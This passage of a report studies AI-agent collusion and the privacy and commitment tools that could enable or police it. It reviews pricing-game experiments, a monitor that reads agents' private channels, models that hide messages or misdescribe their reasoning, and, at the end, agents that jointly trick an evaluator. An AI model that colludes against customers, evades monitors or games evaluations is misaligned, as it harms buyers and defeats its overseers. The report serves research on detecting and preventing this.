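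The grade also doesn't measure harm to customers. In the earlier study that this experiment replicates, each firm often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This would be graded as severe collusion, but with the two firms favoring different products, their combined output of each would be 85 units, compared with about 73 under competition. Customers would pay 57.50 instead of 63.33. Firms without rules earned a combined 79,829 per run on average, which competing firms would earn in about 28 rounds. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the earlier study, the firms earned less than they would have by competing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforced sanctions change how agents divide a market, but weaker evidence that they protect customers.

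### Which human remedies have been tried

Idowu and colleagues propose adapting five kinds of human anti-collusion measure to AI agents: sanctions, leniency for whistleblowers, monitoring, market design and governance. Researchers have tested sanctions, monitoring and market design on language-model agents, but apparently not leniency. Governance includes codes of conduct, signed declarations and staff rotation, and the closest researchers have come to testing it is giving agents a written ban on collusion.

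Sanctions also reduced collusion in a pricing game. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. When the prompt stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profits, 76 per cent of runs ended with prices above the competitive level. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Charging the firms the damages a cartel could expect to pay, which grow with the overcharge, brought prices close to that level. Idowu and colleagues cite a similar result for simpler learning programs, whose collusion almost disappeared as the penalty increased.

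Warnings can also make a weak model behave erratically. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tests of a small reasoning model in a similar game, where the competitive price was 1.47 and a monopolist would charge 1.93. The model charged 1.67 on average by default and 1.90 when told to avoid collusion. Adding a definition of a cartel to the prompt raised the price to 2.07. Profits fell each time, so the model was apparently pricing badly rather than colluding more effectively, though customers would still have paid more.

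Changes to the market had some of the largest effects. In Garra's experiment, adding an active third seller reduced prices more than expected damages did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11 per cent above it with four and 3 per cent above it with five. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning program also prevented lasting collusion. Mixing different language models may not be enough, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones.

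### What an auditor can tell

Monitoring agents' messages and threatening penalties can reduce collusion, but pressure from a principal may cancel the effect. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) simulated an auction with five buyers and five sellers, where the competitive price was $90. Sellers who could message one another traded at an average of $90.52. When an overseer read the messages and the prompt threatened colluders with the loss of their trading licences, the average fell to $86.24. It rose to $96.16 when the agents also received a note from the chief executive saying that those with poor profit margins would be decommissioned. That was almost the same as the average with the note and no overseer.

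Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor that read the private channel and reported side deals to the whole team. It cut the advantage of pairs told to collude from 3.80 to 0.42. However, it flagged any private agreement about who would take which job, even harmless ones, so it would also discourage useful coordination. The monitor also had to be able to read the messages, and encryption could prevent that. Language models have shown some ability to hide messages from monitors even without encryption.

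Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in pricing games and concluded that auditing agents' written reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion. The most collusive model openly reported its intention to cooperate but misdescribed how it reached its decisions. The model that described its decisions most accurately still charged more than the competitive price.

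Prices alone can mislead an auditor too. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that high prices are collusive only if firms punish a member that cheats. To test for punishment, they copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare its rival's behavior in the two markets. Both markets use the same random numbers, so any difference beyond a little computing noise comes from the price cut.

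Researchers trained some copies of a small model against an opponent that always matched the model's last price, and others against one that regularly undercut it. Two copies trained against the same opponent then played each other. With either kind of training, they typically charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The copies trained against the price-matcher did not respond when the other player cut its price by 10 per cent, so undercutting was profitable. Those trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full, which made undercutting unprofitable in four of nine training runs. An auditor who saw only prices and profits could not have distinguished the two kinds of copies.

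Among nine untrained pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Others wrote about price wars but never started one. High prices may therefore often come from agents that misunderstand their market, which calls for a different remedy than collusion does. The test requires an auditor to copy the agents, and firms may not want to reveal their prompts or models. The test could perhaps run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that shows the auditor only the results.

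### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave agents real cryptographic tools. The secret channels carried ordinary messages that the other agents couldn't see but the researchers could. No published study appears to have given language-model agents secure computation, zero-knowledge proofs or real sealed hardware and measured whether they colluded more. Schmidt Sciences' call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, covers both privacy-preserving ways to detect collusion and zero-knowledge methods for verifying agents' properties.

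An experiment could give the three hauliers' agents both a joint order to carry and a chance to profit by keeping lorries in the yard. The agents would do both tasks under each of these conditions:

| Condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Messages that the overseer can read | The starting point for comparison |
| The same number and length of messages, hidden from the overseer | Secrecy, without any extra capacity to communicate |
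| Hidden messages, secure computation and zero-knowledge proofs | Whether agents coordinate more when they can combine and verify private figures |
| The same tools, plus deposits that cheats forfeit | Whether binding commitments make agreements hold |
| All the tools, but only for questions the overseer has approved, with a log it can open | Whether oversight prevents the harm and preserves the benefit |

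The main results would be how many orders the hauliers delivered and what customers paid. Forcing one agent to break the agreement, as Tran and Yu did, would show whether the others enforced it. The experiment should describe the tools neutrally, because calling them unfair can make a model refuse tools it would otherwise use.

Deposits could make the biggest difference, because colluding agents could use them to bind themselves to an agreement. Some of Nakamura and colleagues' agents agreed to collude but didn't follow through, and enforceable contracts greatly increased cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' games. A cartel with binding agreements might therefore succeed where private talk alone would fail, in which case the existing experiments understate the risk.

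## Systems in use: auctions, wage statistics, blockchains and rent-setting software

Most of these experiments used private information that researchers had made up, but farmers, employers, traders and landlords have entrusted real secrets to secure computation, smart contracts and shared software. Few of them used AI agents, but agents would face many of the same problems.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

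Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only processor, under contracts that fixed how much each could deliver. They rarely traded these contracts until the European Union cut its support for sugar beet, which made it urgent to move production to the farms where it was most profitable. In January 2008, farmers traded contracts in a nationwide auction. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the auction in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* and say that, as far as they know, it was the first large practical use of secure computation.

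Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. As the price rises, farmers offer to sell more contracts and to buy fewer, so at some price supply and demand roughly match. Everyone then trades at that price.

The bids revealed a farm's productivity and finances. Danisco was renegotiating its contracts with the farmers and could have used this information against them, so the farmers did not want it to run the auction. But some farmers had pledged their contracts to Danisco as security for debts, so Danisco would not leave the auction to the growers' association, DKS. A consultancy would have been expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on how it would protect the bids.

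Instead, Danisco, DKS and a research project called SIMAP each ran one of three servers. The servers held the bids as shares under Shamir's scheme, so no server could read a bid alone, but any two could have by pooling their shares. They compared total supply and demand at the middle of the price range, discarded the half that could not contain the clearing price, and repeated this about 12 times. They then revealed the clearing price and how much each farmer traded at it, but not what anyone would have traded at other prices.

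The researchers had considered a simpler method, in which one party shuffles the encrypted bids and another decrypts them without knowing whose they are. They rejected it because even anonymous bids would show how much farmers as a group would trade at every other price, which could help a monopolist such as Danisco set its terms.

In the auction, 1,229 farmers traded about 25,000 tons of production rights. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* reports that the computation took about thirty minutes. The researchers did not time the live auction themselves, because they did not want to compute anything beyond what they had told the participants. In tests with random bids, most of the time was spent decrypting the input, about 9 million numbers for an auction of this size, and the secure comparisons took negligible time.

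In a survey after the bidding, 78 per cent of respondents agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential. This shows that farmers cared about secrecy, but not that it changed how they bid.

The protocol assumed that all three server operators would follow the rules. It also did not check that bids were well formed. Bogetoft and colleagues thought bidders were too unlikely to take apart the bidding program and write a new one to justify adding a defence. That was a reasonable judgement about farmers in 2008, but it would not be reasonable for AI agents, which can rewrite a program in minutes.

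### The Boston wage study

In 2013, the city of Boston wanted to measure gender and racial pay gaps using employers' records. Many companies pledged to help but feared lawsuits if their payroll data leaked. *PETs in Practice*, an Open Data Institute case study (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), reports that outside organisations did not want to hold the data either, because they might be sued too. Boston University solved this problem by proposing secure computation.

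Each employer adds a large random number, called a mask, to each of its payroll totals. It sends the masked totals to the university and the masks to a separate organisation, originally the Boston Women's Workforce Council. Suppose two firms pay their female managers $40 million and $60 million, and choose masks of 713 and 288 (in millions). The university receives 753 and 348, which add up to 1,101, and the masks add up to 1,001. The difference is the true total, $100 million, and neither organisation has seen either firm's figure.

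In 2017, 114 employers submitted data on 166,705 employees, about 16 per cent of the Greater Boston workforce. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, black women 52 and Hispanic women 49, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*.

The employers had to trust the university and the council not to collude, since together they could have unmasked every figure. They also relied on the university's web page to mask the data properly, and on one another to submit correct numbers. An employer could resubmit its data while a session was open, but once it closed, nobody could find a faulty entry among the masked ones.

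The university team met a related problem in 2018, when nine companies used a version of the system to report their spending with local minority-owned businesses. One company's figure was above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team raised the limit during the session without exposing anyone else's data. It learned only that this company's figure was above the old limit, which the company's public earnings reports already implied. AI agents that invent figures, as some of Park and colleagues' agents did, could distort such a total without anyone noticing.

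The study has continued, and Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gap between men and women fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. The cryptography made it possible to measure this change but probably did not cause it, and some of the fall may come from different companies taking part. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* reports that Massachusetts has also chosen the university to build a statewide system. A 2024 law requires employers with 100 or more employees to submit wage data.

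### Why so few have followed

Both projects had unusually favourable conditions. The participants distrusted one another but all wanted the same result, and nobody they would all accept was willing to hold the data. The calculations needed little more than addition and comparison. People also agreed on the question in advance and asked it only once a session, so nobody could extract secrets by repeating it.

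Researchers also did much of the work free or at reduced cost. Bogetoft and colleagues therefore accept that their auction does not prove secure computation can pay for itself, but they note that later auctions can reuse the software. Full deployments were still relatively rare by early 2024. Himmelsbach and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of precedents, which makes it hard to adapt a protocol to each new use.

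AI agents could reduce that cost by adapting the software themselves. But Boston's wage study took two years to go from idea to launch, largely because the university had to persuade nervous companies to take part and make the system easy for non-technical staff to use. The computation took few resources. An agent can write a protocol in an afternoon, but its principal's lawyers may still want months to decide whether to trust it. The Boston team chose a simple protocol partly so that it could explain it to business leaders. Agents that design a new protocol for each deal would lose this advantage.

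With sealed hardware, the parties could send their data to a trusted box, which seems quicker. Bogetoft and colleagues objected that rivals would have to agree on who installs, updates and backs up the box, and that attackers would have a single target. Attestation now answers part of this objection, but the physical attacks of 2025 show that it still matters who looks after the machine.

### Binding commitments on blockchains

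A blockchain is a record of transactions, with identical copies kept on many computers. On some blockchains, such as Ethereum, users can publish smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out according to their code. Haulier C could use one to lock up the deposit for its delivery promise, but the contract cannot detect whether the lorry arrives, so somebody has to report it.

Trading programs routinely make commitments like this, often for large sums. Most are much simpler than language models, but they are software agents that handle real money and face determined opponents.

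Their transactions wait to take effect until a computer called a block producer puts them into a block, in an order it chooses. Anyone who can see the waiting transactions and influence their order can profit, and this profit is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

Suppose an automated exchange holds $100,000 and 120,000 tokens, charges no fees, and sets its price by keeping the product of these two amounts constant. An agent sends $30,000 to buy tokens. This would raise the exchange's dollars to 130,000, so its tokens would have to fall to about 92,300, and the agent would receive about 27,700. But a bot detects the pending order and places one trade just before it and another just after.

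| Trade | Dollars in the exchange | Tokens in the exchange | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 120,000 | |
| Bot pays $20,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 tokens |
| Agent pays $30,000 | 150,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 tokens |
| Bot sells its 20,000 tokens | 120,000 | 100,000 | $30,000 |

The bot makes $10,000, and the agent gets about 7,700 fewer tokens than it would have without the bot. Trading just ahead of a known order is called front-running. The agent can protect itself by cancelling the order automatically if it would receive fewer than, say, 27,000 tokens. But the agent has then published its limit, which is private information much like a haulier's lowest acceptable rate, and a bot that can read the limit can buy just enough to leave the agent with exactly 27,000.

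### Blockchains as a test bed for AI agents

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should use blockchains to test whether AI agents can cooperate. Much research on cooperation assumes that agents can read one another's programs, or that a trustworthy mediator will enforce their agreements. On a blockchain, opponents can make money by violating either assumption.

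Front-running shows what can go wrong with the first assumption. A waiting transaction is a small program that others can read. The block producer can simulate it as often as it likes before choosing its own move, while the sender has already committed. In the theory of program equilibrium, agents read each other, which helps them cooperate, but here only the block producer can read the other side's program, and it uses that advantage to take money from the sender.

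Sun and colleagues expect similar problems wherever AI agents rely on a mediator. An agent might bribe the mediator to give a false report of its program, or block its rivals' messages so that their commitments arrive too late. Agents in earlier experiments also learned to propose contracts that gave them almost all the gains from cooperation.

There are two ways to make a mediator or an agent keep its commitments. It can prove cryptographically that it ran the right program, but in 2023 this made a small language model such as GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times slower. Alternatively, others can monitor it and punish it if it cheats. Most real systems used monitoring and punishment because it was cheaper, but this fails when one act of cheating can earn more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss from an attack of this kind.

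They were probably referring to an attack in April 2023 that took about $25 million from front-running bots, by US prosecutors' estimate. The bots' trades went through a relay, an intermediary that hides a block's contents until the chosen block producer has signed a promise to publish it unchanged. According to a May 2024 indictment, two brothers who controlled a block producer placed orders as bait for the bots, then sent the relay a false signature. When the relay revealed the block, the brothers replaced some of its transactions, leaving the bots with almost worthless tokens. The brothers pleaded not guilty, and their trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict.

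The relay was supposed to disclose information only to a party that had bound itself not to exploit it, as DiGiovanni and Clifton propose in theory. But the relay did not check the promise properly, and the promise was too weak. An Ethereum block producer's deposit was worth less than $100,000 at the time, so even losing all of it would have been a small loss compared with $25 million.

Developers have since tried to hide transactions from the people who order them. In November 2024, the MEV research company Flashbots and two partners launched BuilderNet, which assembles blocks inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). A year later, the paper TEE.fail showed that someone with a forged attestation could join BuilderNet, read the hidden transactions and front-run them without detection.

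Language models have also begun to attack smart contracts in tests. In an experiment Anthropic reported in December 2025, models found ways to steal a simulated $4.6 million from copies of contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. Newer models are much more capable, so developers should assume that any agent offered a smart contract will look for mistakes in it.

Sun and colleagues mostly worked for organisations that build or invest in blockchains, so they had a stake in the idea. The idea is still useful for studying agents that trade with strangers, because the incentives are real and the attackers are inventive. It applies less to the three hauliers, who know one another, expect to do business again and can go to court.

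### Vote buyers that nobody can see

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that manages shared money by voting through smart contracts. Suppose a DAO has $10 million and 100,000 votes are usually cast on each proposal. A buyer who pays $5 each for 50,001 votes spends about $250,000 and can then award itself the $10 million. Each seller gives up a share of the fund worth $100 per vote, but selling looks attractive to each of them because one vote is unlikely to change the result.

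In ordinary vote buying, the seller may take the money and vote the other way, the buyer may not pay, and either may reveal the deal. In 2018, Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels described how sealed hardware could remove these risks in a scheme they called a Dark DAO.

To vote, a member signs a message with a secret key. In a Dark DAO, the member's key exists only inside a TEE. A program in the TEE gives the buyer control of the member's votes, pays the member automatically, and lets the member use the key for everything else. Attestation convinces each side that the other cannot cheat. The votes look normal to everyone else, and the sellers need not know who the buyer is or how many others have sold their votes. James Austgen and colleagues built working prototypes in 2023. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether anyone was using such a system in a real vote.

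A normal zero-knowledge proof that a member knows the key does not help, because a TEE that holds the key can produce one on the member's behalf. In *Complete Knowledge* (2023), Mahimna Kelkar, Kushal Babel and colleagues designed proofs that someone has full and unrestricted control of a key. One version relies on a TEE to certify that its user can obtain the key itself. Another requires the user to do a very large number of hash calculations with the key in a short time, on the kind of chip used to mine Bitcoin, because a TEE that kept the key hidden would be too slow. Dziembowski and colleagues' snitching scheme uses much the same method against conspirators.

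If every voter must give such a proof, a buyer can no longer be sure that a seller will vote as agreed. This protects secret ballots well but public votes much less, since the buyer can wait to see how someone voted before paying.

An overseer who requires every agent to prove full control of its keys would prevent secret vote selling and many cartel agreements, but would also stop honest agents from binding themselves. For example, haulier C binds itself by giving a TEE control of its bookings, which is technically the same as what the vote seller does. It seems better to require the proof only where independence matters, such as in votes and sealed-bid auctions.

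### RealPage and the landlords

Rivals can also coordinate through software they buy separately. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to American landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's programs, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, collected landlords' records of rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy, often directly from the software landlords used to run their buildings. RealPage used this non-public data to train its models and to calculate recommendations for competing landlords, so a rival's records could influence the rent a landlord charged even if the landlord never saw them.

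The department alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and align their prices. It also alleged that RealPage had used its huge store of data to monopolise the market for rent-setting software. Some features seemed to push rents upwards. The programs calculated a normal price range from competitors' data, and would recommend rents above the range but not below it. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage organised.

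RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reported that it would pay no financial penalty and admit no wrongdoing. The main terms are:

| Subject | What RealPage must do |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Use only the owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training its models | Use rivals' non-public data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
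| Price ranges | Let recommendations fall below the range by as much as they may rise above it |
| Meetings | Hold no discussions of pricing strategies, or of market trends based on non-public data |
| Oversight | Pay for a monitor for three years, and let the department inspect its code and interview its staff |

For example, if the normal range is $1,400 to $1,600 and a landlord allows rents up to 5 per cent above it, the program must also be able to go 5 per cent below it, to $1,330. The agreement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

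A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The government had defended it against a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Renters' lawsuits ended with settlements of nearly $360 million, which a court in Tennessee approved in October (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

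Other claims against RealPage continue. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves nothing for the states to pursue, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states have asked the court to reject that argument. A judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's separate case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

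### Would encryption have made a difference?

If the landlords had encrypted their records and a secure computation had given each of them only a recommended rent, RealPage's employees could not have read the records or mentioned them to other clients. That would have prevented some of the alleged sharing of information. It might also have weakened RealPage's hold on the market, because the company would not have had a readable store of its clients' data.

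Encrypting the landlords' data would have hidden it, but they would have received the same recommendations and renters would have paid the same rents. In the department's account, much of the harm came from competitors setting prices with a common model that drew on all their data. The cartel models lead to a similar conclusion about intermediaries that tell their clients very little.

Secure computation probably would not have changed the legal position either. RealPage defended its practices partly on the grounds that its data were "aggregated and anonymized", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The terms negotiated by the US Department of Justice leave little room for that defence. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), a proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, covers information that could reveal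 rents or demand "individually or when aggregated" with data from other properties. Willow Bridge's own pricing software may not use other companies' non-public data "in any way", or combine data from buildings with different owners. A secure computation does combine the data, even though nobody can read it. These terms bind only one company, and a court might treat another case differently, but a firm would be unwise to rely on encryption as a defence.

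Encryption could make such a case harder to prove, because investigators would find fewer readable records. It could also help investigators if a court required a design that supported inspection. RealPage must let the department inspect its code, but reading the code does not confirm that the same code sets the rents. An attestation could confirm that it does. A zero-knowledge proof could show that all the training data were more than a year old without giving the inspector every tenant's lease, provided that the records carried reliable dates.

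The case is a warning about AI agents that work for competing firms but get their advice from one provider. Their prices could move together even if they never exchange a message and each is only trying to follow good advice. The case does not show whether agents would set up such an arrangement themselves, because people designed RealPage's software and chose to use it. The federal case against RealPage never went to trial, so the settlement does not establish how much the software raised rents.

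### Signed mandates and attestation for AI agents

AI agents that spend money create a more basic problem because shops need to know that the customer authorised the purchase. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digitally signed instructions called mandates. For example, a customer can sign a mandate for an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than £200 as soon as they go on sale. The agent can then buy them while the customer is asleep. A customer who is present signs a second mandate for the exact items and price. In a dispute, the shop and the bank can check what the customer signed.

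Mandates make agents easier to oversee because they leave evidence of who authorised what, but they do not show that the agent made a good choice. A seller could talk the agent into paying £199 for tickets that others bought for £120, and the purchase would still be within the mandate. A seller that was allowed to read the mandate would know the highest price it could charge and would not need to persuade the agent. The customer could keep the limit private by giving the seller a zero-knowledge proof that the price is within it.

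Attestation is also in everyday use for AI, though mainly between a user and a provider. Since 2024, Apple has processed some AI requests from its phones on servers that must first prove they are running software from a public list. This is meant to stop even Apple from reading the requests. Attestation can therefore work routinely without users having to understand it. But Apple's system protects one person's data at a time and does not have to handle rivals who want a joint answer from their combined secrets.

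Checking each agent separately may also miss what several agents do together. Duclaux and colleagues cite 2026 reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In these reports, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others.
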